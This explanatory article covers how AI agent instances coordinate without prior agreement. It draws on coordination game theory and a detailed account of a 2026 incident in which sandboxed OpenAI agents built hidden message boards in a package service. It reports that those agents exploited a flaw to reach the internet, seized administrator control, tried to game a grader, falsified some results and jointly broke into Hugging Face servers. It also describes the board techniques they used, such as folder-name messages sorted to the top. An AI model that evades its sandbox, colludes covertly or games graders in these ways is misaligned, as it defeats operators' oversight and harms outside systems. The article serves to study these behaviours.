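# How copies of one AI model find each other by exploiting the same weaknesses

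## What it takes to meet without an agreement

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly computer commands, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies often run hundreds or thousands of copies of one model at once, giving each its own task and expecting it to work alone. Copies can still make contact through anything that several of them can reach and change, such as a file store or a publicly editable web page. How they do this without prior arrangement is partly a question for game theorists, who have studied the human version of the problem since the 1960s. It is also a question for computer security, because the copies usually meet somewhere the operators provided for another purpose. The largest publicly documented case dates from mid-2026, when copies of OpenAI's models exchanged messages through a shared software service.

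### Models, policies and instances

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. For any input text, the weights determine the probability of each possible continuation, and therefore of each action that a continuation might contain, such as opening a file or editing a page. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models and people coordinate, expresses the same idea as a mapping from possible inputs to probability distributions over a set of actions.

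An instance is one running copy of the model. Researchers usually call it an agent when it acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Philosophers also distinguish the model's weights from an instance. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise the character of an AI, reports that the literature lists both among six possible meanings of an AI's "self".

Instances of one policy do not all do the same thing. One may be repairing a program while another looks up statistics. Even on a shared task, their contexts (everything each instance has read and written so far) diverge. If two instances get different error messages in the first minute, the same policy then gives them different probabilities for what to write next. Even when task and context are identical, their output can differ because the software draws each piece of text at random according to those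 probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary.

Suppose a policy gives probability 0.7 to writing on one page, 0.2 to a second page and 0.1 to a third. Two instances that draw independently in identical situations choose the same page with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Ballestero and colleagues call this probability the agreement rate.

Operators commonly confine each agent to a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions and restricts what they can affect. The isolation is seldom total, because agents need things from outside. OpenAI's agents, for example, had to install software, so the company gave them access to a shared package service.

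A weakness is a flaw or unintended permission in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a way of using it. Some exploits take great skill, such as those that turn a programming error into an administrator's powers, but others take almost none. For example, if a service lets all users create folders and see the names of each other's folders, a user can leave a message in a folder name. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the OpenAI case, found that the ordinary permissions for installing packages were enough to post messages this way.

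### Two friends and two cafés

Two friends lose each other in a town with two cafés, the Anchor and the Bell, and can't call each other. Each would be equally happy to meet at either café, and neither gains anything by sitting in one alone. The table gives the first friend's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second friend goes to the Anchor | Second friend goes to the Bell |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend goes to the Anchor** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
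| **First friend goes to the Bell** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does well only if its choice matches the others'. The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) opens with a meeting problem of this kind. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Meeting at the Anchor is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched to the Bell would drop from 1 to 0. Meeting at the Bell is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two combinations in which the friends go to different places are not equilibria, because either friend would gain by switching.

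The friends would be content with either equilibrium, and the payoffs give them no way to select one. Swapping the cafés' names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for the Anchor is an equally good argument for the Bell. Ballestero and colleagues state the general result that a strategy that ignores the options' labels must choose each option with equal probability. Friends who do this meet half the time, and with *n* cafés they meet on average once in *n* attempts. Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, because if one friend tosses a coin, the other has an even chance of meeting them at either café, but it is worth only half as much as a certain meeting.

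Thinking harder about the other person does not break the tie. Each friend's best café is wherever the other will go. Both can work this out, and can work out that the other has too, and still not know which café to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a long tradition in game theory of trying to derive a single answer from rationality and the payoffs. Under its most developed theory, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two diners in this position should randomize. The encyclopedia concludes that something from psychology or experience has to be added.

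People can often make the same choice without agreeing on it first. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they name the same one. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to all parties, so that each expects the others to choose it.

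### From a shared place to an exchange

In the café game, the two friends succeed as soon as they are in the same room. Instances that reach the same place must also find a trace left there by others, recognise that it came from other instances, and be able to answer it before they have made contact.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which these steps succeed and fail separately. Copies of a model took a quiz, each in its own sandbox with private notes that held only some of the answers. The rules forbade sharing. The copies could all edit one wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. In one game with four copies, two knew the figure for Kansas and wrote it on a page whose title restated the question. A third copy typed the same title and read the figure. The fourth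 typed "Kansas", found nothing and guessed. It had reached the same wiki as the others but not the page they used, so "the same place" has to mean a spot where a copy can see the trace.

Copies that reach the same page can share answers only if at least one of them has posted there. Copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, posted answers they held in only 3 to 7% of rounds. Of the five models that Tan and colleagues ran in groups of every size, it had the lowest rate of illicit sharing. The smaller Qwen3-8B posted in roughly nine rounds out of ten and had a much higher rate of illicit sharing.

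Recognition is less closely tied to the other requirements. Qwen3-8B copies that found an answer used it 98 to 99% of the time, even though the wiki did not show who had written what and the standard prompt never mentioned that the other players were copies of the same model. Information can therefore pass from one instance to another before either has identified anyone. Recognition allows a deliberate exchange, in which an instance asks a question because it thinks the text in front of it was written by a party that may come back. The instance need not know that this party has the same weights, and models seem poor at telling. When Tan and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a set of rewritten notes and asked which ones it had written, it claimed 37% of those it had rewritten and 19% of those rewritten by other models. Qwen3-8B claimed nearly all of them, whichever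 model had written them.

The second party can answer only in a place where both parties can write. If it can only read the page, information passes in one direction. The chance of a full exchange is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance, a given pair would complete the exchange about 41% of the time. Blocking any one step prevents a conversation, but if only recognition or reply is blocked, information can still leak one way.

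The parties in this sequence don't need to be present at the same time, provided the trace lasts. Suppose that each friend visits one café for one hour, picked at random from the twelve hours of the day when both cafés are open. They meet with probability 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 24. If the cafés have noticeboards and the first to arrive always pins up a note, they only need to choose the same café, so the chance of contact rises to 1 in 2. The first visitor has to check the board again to see a reply, but not at any particular time. In the OpenAI case, METR describes an agent that found the others' messages and joined in about ten hours after the first message. The first trace doesn't have to be a message to anyone. OpenAI found that contact often began with a note that an agent had stored as its own external memory.

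### Three explanations for the shared place

The first step is the puzzling one, and it has three possible explanations. The place may be a bottleneck, which everyone reaches because there is almost nowhere else to go. If the Bell is shut, both friends will end up at the Anchor whatever each expects the other to do. The second explanation is correlated discovery, in which separate searchers find the same thing because they search alike or because it is easy to find. Two friends who each want only a coffee may meet at the Anchor because both habitually enter the first café on the left, or because its sign is visible from across the town. The third is focal reasoning, in which each party chooses a place because it expects the others to choose it. A friend who prefers the Bell goes to the Anchor because they expect the other to look there.

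An observer who finds the friends at one table cannot tell which of these happened. The explanations predict different behavior when something in the situation changes.

| Change | Bottleneck | Correlated discovery | Focal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open more places that would serve as well | Visits can spread out | Visits stay where the shared habit or the easy find leads | Visits stay on the option that stands out |
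| Replace some instances with a different model | They arrive all the same | They go elsewhere if likeness was the cause, and still arrive if the place is easy to find | They arrive if the same option stands out to them |
| Remove any reason to meet | No change | No change | Agreement falls or moves to another option |

The bottom row best isolates focal reasoning, and Ballestero and colleagues built their experiment around it. They asked 16 models and about 300 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another group won only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner. With no reason to match, two instances of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. With a reason to match, the rates rose to 72% and 31%. Most of the agreement between instances therefore occurred even when they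 had no reason to think about a partner, and the incentive added 14 points.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. Agreement between instances of Qwen3-32B rose from 37% to 65%, while for one of the Claude models it fell from 89% to 79%. The incentive could also change which answer the models agreed on. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they were merely picking a positive number and 78.8% when they were trying to match, a shift that habit alone does not explain. The comparison had a flaw, because only the prompts with an incentive told the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the plain task, baseline agreement fell to 45%, so strategy appears to contribute more than the original comparison suggested.

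Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this text can mislead about the size of the effect. In the same experiment, the share of reasoning texts that discussed what a partner would find obvious, or which option was uniquely prominent, rose by 68 percentage points when matching was rewarded, nearly five times the rise in actual agreement. Many instances evidently reasoned about the partner and then gave an answer on which they would have agreed anyway. The timing of such remarks is more useful. If an instance reached a place before it learned that other parties existed, it cannot have chosen that place for their sake, so only a bottleneck or correlated discovery can explain its arrival.

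Pairing different models helps show whether copies meet because a place is easy to find or because the searchers are alike. From the page titles their copies chose, Tan and colleagues calculated that two Qwen3-8B copies would pick the same title with probability 0.30 and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, but one of each with probability only 0.054. A title that was obvious to any reader would have attracted both models, so the matches came mostly from the copies' likeness. This comparison cannot rule out focal reasoning, however, because two models may also differ in what they expect a partner to find obvious. Agreement also fell in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues when they paired different models, to 36% without an incentive to match and 52% with one.

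Telling instances more about their partners has so far had little effect. When trying to match, models told that their partner was an identical copy agreed only 1.7 points more often than models told only that it was another language model. Gemma copies in the wiki game put 91 to 95% of their first notes on a single title, whether the prompt called the other players instances of the same agent or "copies of you". These results suggest that the partner's identity matters little to where instances go. They don't show how much it matters to know that there is a partner, because every version of the prompts mentioned another player.

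All these comparisons are cleanest for the first copies to arrive. Tan and colleagues distinguish default salience (what stands out to a copy before it has seen anything another copy did) from precedent (what other copies have visibly done). In one test, they put a page that 64 Gemma copies had filled with notes into games with only two copies. The share of copies that posted an answer after reading the page rose from 20% to 63%. Once a place has filled up, its popularity is weak evidence about what brought the first copies there.

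## How isolated agents met in OpenAI's 2026 evaluations

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another inside Artifactory, a commercial service that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory stored copies of packages of ready-made software so that agents could install them without connecting to the internet. Many of the agents' sandboxes had no internet access, so Artifactory was one of the few outside systems they could reach. METR notes that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents on the same installation could therefore see signs of each other's work even when none of them was trying to communicate.

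Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report and the outside review, both published on 26 August 2026. Two METR researchers wrote the review with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had first disclosed the message board three weeks earlier in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The first notes

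Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report. The first messages came from agents with tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents, but the attempt failed and left a stray file there.

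On 12 May another agent could not get a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and might see a note left in Artifactory. It thought this was unlikely to work (the reasoning quoted in OpenAI's summary of the incident ends with "but likely no"), but it posted the note anyway, asking whoever found the file to upload it.

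OpenAI reports no reply to that note. The next day, other agents probing Artifactory began to find similar notes, and over time they added their own requests. These agents had turned to Artifactory because their tasks were blocked and it was one of the few services they could reach, and they could easily recognise a request for help as coming from another agent. They could answer because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files. According to the technical report, the agents built and used the May board with those credentials, without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI's summary says agents found ways to "exploit" its infrastructure to communicate, which in May meant using a permission for something other than its purpose.

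The board contributed to the more serious intrusions that followed. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information that other agents had posted. The agents had met while looking for a way around a blocked task, and what they told each other then helped them find further weaknesses.

The practice also spread beyond the original files. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory installation to 17 June. METR saw one transcript from this period. It came from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator control of the service, on 26 June. In the transcript, the agent comes across a bulletin board that agents with different tasks kept in the descriptive labels attached to stored items.

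Some OpenAI staff had noticed the message board by then. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

### The wipe and the return

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July, found that someone had gained administrator control, and took the service offline. OpenAI launched a rebuilt version on 6 July. The company removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the routes agents had used to take control, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make.

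The rebuild, meant to protect the service against a takeover, also erased every message on the board. OpenAI calls this a side effect, because the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were exchanging messages again, using a different method. They asked Artifactory for discussion pages with invented names, and the service stored the names where other agents could read them. About five hours later, another agent started a second board, made of folder names, in a different part of the service, and this became the main board of the incident. Removing the shared login had not prevented this, because agents could write to the board with only the permissions needed to install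 packages.

The board's return in July may not show that the agents independently invented a new meeting place after OpenAI removed the earlier one. According to the technical report, the model that built the July board had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced unauthorised communication. Erasing the notes did not change the model's weights, so the July agents may have started with a learned inclination to communicate without authorisation.

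### How the main board began

The evaluation that resumed on 7 July was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. An agent receives a program with a known bug and must use that bug to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for several days.

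The founder of the main board was one of these agents, and it began by looking for a way to cheat. It thought Artifactory might contain code or leak other information, so it examined the service and discovered that it could create folders there. It made several test folders to find out how it could use this.

Seven hours after that discovery, the founder concluded that its task was impossible. The program discarded whatever the bug produced, so the bug could never reveal the flag. By then the founder had also noticed that many other agents were using the same installation of Artifactory. It reasoned that some of them "may solve same or related tasks", and that agents could exchange messages through folder names. In its first message, at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it named its task, briefly described the problem with the bug, and asked for ideas.

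The founder had therefore reached Artifactory and learned how to create folders before it thought of writing to anyone, so it cannot have gone there hoping to be found. A bottleneck explains its arrival well, because it wanted something from outside its sandbox and had almost nowhere else to look. Its expectations about other agents played a part only later, when it decided to leave a message where it thought they might see it.

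It also learned of the other agents before any of them had left a message. Agents that install packages leave a record of what they fetched, and METR describes agents inferring from this kind of activity that others were running in parallel.

The founder did not know that other agents had started a board on the same service about five hours earlier. The two groups had apparently thought of passing messages through it independently. Like the copy that typed "Kansas" into the shared wiki and found nothing, the founder was on the right service but had not reached the place where the others were writing. METR found that the newer board quickly became much more popular than the older one, but does not explain why.

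The two investigations give different times for the start of the main board. OpenAI's table of events puts the first message in a folder name at 16:01 UTC, about seven hours before METR's time for the founder's request for help. The founder discovered around 16:01 that it could create folders, so OpenAI's entry may record its first test folder, though neither document says so.

### How other agents found it

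The founder had left its request in the part of Artifactory that stored material fetched from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. This area held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and roughly 1.2 million of them belonged to the message board. METR estimates from a sample that more than 90% of the remaining entries came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. An agent that tried to cheat using Artifactory was therefore likely to pass through this area.

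The few messages on the board stayed visible among so many entries because their names all began with "zz". The tool that agents normally used to read this area sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so the messages came first. METR suggests that the founder may have got the idea from an existing entry that happened to begin with those letters.

Newcomers almost immediately recognised what they had found. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another inferred that hundreds of agents might be running in parallel, some of them on the same task as itself. METR was struck by how readily newcomers understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, including the founder's first. It suggests that writers and readers may have shared enough context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. METR did not test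 this explanation, and the newcomers' excitement is not evidence for it, since almost any reader would infer from a message headed "help" that someone was there.

According to METR's reconstruction, most of the other agents joined in after finding the founder's folders and following its example. If so, they reached the area independently but learned what to do there from precedent, in Tan and colleagues' sense of the word. The founder, however, supposed in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. Its mistake is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of how a meeting came about.

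### From one request to a working group

Three hours after the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and the many that joined accounted for much of this growth.

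The 1.2 million entries far outnumber the messages because names had a length limit, so agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. METR identified about 5,900 files, which accounted for over a million entries, and about 63,000 other messages.

Many of those messages were part of real exchanges. By 13 July, METR had counted about 19,300 questions and requests, which were especially common on the first evening. It also counted about 24,800 messages that named a particular agent as sender or recipient, which it considers an undercount. Agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and told others where to put a reply.

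One exchange shows how contact could outlast an agent's own run. The agent that joined about ten hours after the first message had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. It introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder packed its research findings into a file and posted it in pieces. The newcomer later became one of the board's main coordinators, as agents began to divide the work among themselves.

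Most of the agents were looking for a way to make the automatic grader pass an unsolvable task. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without using the bugs, but they wrongly believed that the grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way.

That belief led the agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find out how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part in the break-in between 10 and 13 July, using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents a week later.

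OpenAI quotes some agents that found the board and read about the attack but declined to help, calling it unethical or out of bounds. They were a small minority. METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. It found that over 90% joined in, although some perhaps only briefly.

Many of the agents using the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. After 13 July, new agents found the board's messages and adopted some of the earlier group's practices. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found stolen key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and on 20 July its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had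 been using for messages.

### Which agents ended up there

Only 1,200 of the agents joined, which is at most 6% of those launched if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Judging by the published figures, they differed from the rest in the tasks they had been given and how long they could keep working.

ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore nearly fifty times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one.

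An unsolved task may still be solvable. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited with the intended bug, a larger share than OpenAI's 22%. The figures may still be compatible, since a model can sometimes obtain a flag by a route the task's designers did not intend. Either way, OpenAI had unknowingly given many agents work they could not finish as instructed.

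METR explains how such a task led agents to Artifactory, the package service. An agent stuck on the bug often considered downloading a different version of the program or looking for instructions online. It had no approved way to browse the internet, so it tried to use Artifactory for more than OpenAI had intended. There it saw other agents' activity or messages.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which is how much thinking OpenAI allowed an agent to do before it had to finish. Some agents were allowed far more than those in OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI concludes that agents with more time were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually find the board.

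Time may also explain part of the difference between tasks. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one with an unsolvable task continues until its budget runs out, so it has longer to find the board even if it is no more inclined to look. The published figures don't separate this effect from a growing willingness to break rules after repeated failure. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks over the same number of working hours would help separate the two.

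Similar weights alone cannot explain this pattern. Almost all the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model, but the rate at which those instances arrived evidently varied with their task. Their shared policy may have made them respond alike to being stuck, but the evaluation caused so many of them to be stuck at the same time, with the same service within reach.

### Limits of the evidence

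METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. Most came from a search for transcripts that mentioned the location of the main board. That search returned 1,196, which is evidently the basis for the figure of about 1,200 participants.

Transcripts chosen this way are useful for reconstructing what happened on the board, but much less useful for explaining why agents reached it. They leave out agents that searched Artifactory and noticed nobody, and any that used only the earlier board. They can't show how likely a blocked agent was to find the others, or whether two instances of one model were more likely to meet than instances of different models. OpenAI's figures on task difficulty and reasoning effort cover a wider population, but don't include the underlying records.

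METR estimates that the transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. It tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. The times of individual actions are less certain because METR had to reconstruct them. Most of its estimates were accurate to within minutes where it could check them, but some could be wrong by hours.

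The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one overlooked a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR says it cannot rule out deliberate deception by the model, although it saw no specific case. These problems affect the message counts less than the accounts of the agents' goals, which often depend on passages an AI chose and summarized.

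Agents also falsified actions or results in at least 7% of the transcripts. In every detected case, they did so as a small test. METR considers it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy of the message board.

OpenAI set the review's dates and questions and could remove any nonpublic information. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, so METR had to paraphrase many others, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

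These restrictions most affect the evidence for the earliest events. The period under review started on 26 June, and almost all the material METR read dated from 7 July or later, so OpenAI is the only source for the notes in May. OpenAI and METR both describe the events of July, but both accounts draw on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI's report draws partly on METR's findings.

### Message boards in other places

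OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory during the ExploitGym runs, but agents also exchanged files through outside services. In September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective described a separate case on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board for roughly two months.

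Events on a group of German-language wikis followed a sequence similar to the one in Artifactory. According to tbreak, a technology site, the agents first tried to edit the wikis on 11 May, a day before the first note in Artifactory. They succeeded on 24 May, and in June they began to address one another and pool their answers. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the dates overlapped with the Hugging Face incident, and inferred from the messages that the agents had a time limit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose these names themselves, so the number of names is only a rough guide to how many agents took part.

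In the comments on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a post about the findings, a reader asked why so many agents settled on one obscure wiki when they had the whole web to choose from. Another commenter replied that the agents, which were supposed only to read web pages, had each searched systematically for sites they could change just by requesting a page, and that DseWiki came early in the search. The commenter added that researchers had reproduced this order with another company's model. If that is right, the restriction on writing left the agents few usable sites, and a shared search order led them to the same one. The explanation is plausible, but a comment is weak evidence.

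Some agents went to sites other than DseWiki. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that researchers had found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents were coordinating on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites the following day, and described the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI disputed the description of the wiki activity as hacking and said it had not seen the researchers' report before publication.

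Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the July incident had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. There is much less evidence about other companies' agents. METR says that people have reported such boards in incidents involving those agents, but it names neither the companies nor the incidents. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, predicted in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into real systems during testing, but a model can do that without meeting another instance.

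## How people and models settle on the same place

Schelling tried problems like that of the two friends on real people. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked a small group to imagine having to meet someone in New York City when they hadn't agreed on a place and couldn't get in touch. He told them the other person faced the same task. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to guess the hour as well, nearly everyone chose noon.

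New York has so many possible meeting places that people who chose at random would almost never meet. Schelling got similar results with questions that weren't about places. Of 42 people who tried to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads. When the task was to match on any positive number, two in five chose 1.

He thought that finding the shared answer takes imagination more than logic, and that almost anything can supply the clue, including symmetry, an analogy, or what two people know about each other. Uniqueness is especially useful because it picks out a single spot, even if that spot is no better than others as a place to wait. For example, people should meet at the house on a map with one house and many crossroads, but at the crossroads on a map with many houses and one crossroads.

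A focal point also depends on who is looking for it. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven to New York arrive at Grand Central. Many of them would have passed through the station even if they weren't meeting anyone, so their choice of Grand Central, the standard example of a focal point, may owe something to a shared route.

### Picking and matching

Schelling had no comparison group, so his results cannot show how much his respondents were thinking about a partner. They may have said "heads" only because it came to mind first. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, dealt with this by giving two groups the same questions. The pickers could give any answer they liked, while the matchers earned a reward only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner.

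When asked to name a flower, about a third of the pickers wrote "rose", compared with two-thirds of the matchers. When asked for a positive number, the pickers most often wrote 7 (about 11%), while the matchers most often wrote 1 (about 40%).

Pickers had no reason to think about anyone else, so their agreement measures shared habit. Matchers differed only in being rewarded for matching, so any change in their answers must come from thinking about the partner. On the coin question, about 76% of pickers chose heads, so two of them would agree with probability 0.76² + 0.24², or about 0.64. Among matchers, 87% chose heads, which raises the probability to about 0.77. Most of the agreement on heads was therefore there without any attempt to match, and the same is probably true of Schelling's 36 out of 42.

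The difference between the two agreement rates can also understate focal reasoning. If every picker wrote 7 and every matcher wrote 1, both groups would agree perfectly and the difference would be zero, even though every matcher had changed their answer to match a partner. Comparing the answers themselves, as well as the agreement rates, would reveal this change.

Ballestero and colleagues take three terms from this work. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when nobody has a reason to match, as 7 does. It has secondary salience if people expect others to think of it. It has Schelling salience if it stands out as the solution to a matching problem, even if nobody would have thought of it otherwise. The number 1 is a natural candidate for Schelling salience because counting starts there.

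### Rival explanations of focal points

People think about their partners, but in the café game this reasoning is circular, because each person's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose. Two theories offer different explanations of how it still helps.

Level-k reasoning assumes that players' guesses about each other start from a level-0 player, who ignores the partner and takes whatever appeals. A level-1 player expects to face a level-0 player and chooses what that player probably chose, a level-2 player does the same for level 1, and so on. In a pure matching game, all the higher levels choose the same option, the one that people believe a level-0 player would take.

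In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" Each looks for a rule that would give the pair the best chance if both followed it, then follows it. The rule may lead to an option neither player would have picked for its own sake.

The theories predict different answers to a question from a later experiment. Players had to pick the same phrase as a partner from "win champagne", "win chocolate", "win money", "win nothing" and "win a trophy", and any match earned the same number of points. A level-k player who thinks most people like money picks "win money". A team reasoner may notice that "win nothing" is the only phrase without a prize, so the rule "choose the odd one out" gives a single answer whatever the partner's tastes.

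People overwhelmingly chose "win money" when asked this question in the experiments reported in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). The paper, by Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, tested the competing theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Besides picking and matching, the experiments included a guessing task, in which people tried to predict a partner's choice. If level-k reasoning explains how people match, their choices in the matching task should be similar to their guesses.

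Aharon and colleagues give the human results as a coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement among five options scores 5. In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when picking, 1.98 when guessing and 2.18 when matching, so guessing accounts for most of the increase from picking to matching. In Amsterdam, the scores were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85. People there agreed much more when matching than when guessing, and they moved towards options that lacked a property all the others had. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Amsterdam results supported team reasoning, that the Nottingham results supported the level-k family of theories, and that people's reasoning depends on the situation.

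Both theories assume that the players see the options in the same terms. Michael Bacharach, an economist who worked on team reasoning, questioned this. In his variable frame theory, people can only follow rules about features they have noticed, and they must consider that their partner may have missed some of them.

Suppose that a town has ten cafés. Two have red doors, which everybody notices, and a third has a small plaque to a poet, which each friend notices with probability *v*. If both friends always go to a red door and choose between the two at random, they meet half the time. Suppose instead that a friend who has noticed the plaque goes there, and one who has not goes to a red door. They then meet for certain if both noticed it, half the time if neither did, and never if only one did. Their chance of meeting is

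*v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2.

This is better than one half only if *v* is greater than two-thirds. So a unique feature that half the population overlooks is worse than an obvious feature that two options share. The friends can also get stuck with the worse rule. Once people who notice the plaque expect each other to go there, going there is each one's best choice whenever *v* is above one-third, even though both friends would do better if everybody ignored the plaque when *v* is below two-thirds.

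Robert Sugden's *A Theory of Focal Points* (1995) treats descriptions as labels that each player attaches to the options by a process neither controls. The players can use only rules that refer to labels, and the best rule is the one most likely to lead both to the same option. The rule "take the first on the list" works perfectly if both players have the same list, but no better than chance if someone has shuffled their lists separately.

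### When the parties want different places

So far neither player has cared where they meet. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested what happens when the players prefer different meeting points. In their simplest game, each player chose X or Y, and both received $5 if they matched. About three-quarters chose X, and pairs matched 64% of the time. The researchers then added ten cents for one player if they matched on X, and ten cents for the other if they matched on Y. Matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

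Most players in that version chose the option that paid their partner more, and so failed to match each other. Level-k reasoning can explain this if unreflective players choose the option that pays them more. A level-1 player expects the partner to do this and gives way, and a partner who reasons the same way gives way too. The label X lost most of its influence once players had unequal payoffs to consider.

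Aharon and colleagues tested language models on a more complicated game with the same tension, using earlier data from students. Discs of different values lie on a board, and each of two players has a home square. Without communicating, both players decide who should get each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The obvious rule is to give each disc to the player whose home square is nearer, but this sometimes means giving the other player a valuable disc.

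Across all the games, pairs of students earned a total of about 51 points. When a model was paired with a student's recorded choices, the total was about 61. With a program that always followed the nearest-player rule, it was 66 or 76, depending on which seat the program took. Two players who claimed everything for themselves would have lost a total of 42 points. The models behaved much like the program, which suggests that a conflict of interest does not stop them from using an obvious rule.

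Copies that want to exchange information may face little conflict of this kind, because any place where all of them can read and write will work. One place may also be better for all of them, for example because messages last longer there. They can then choose it for that reason, without needing a focal point.

### Language models in the same games

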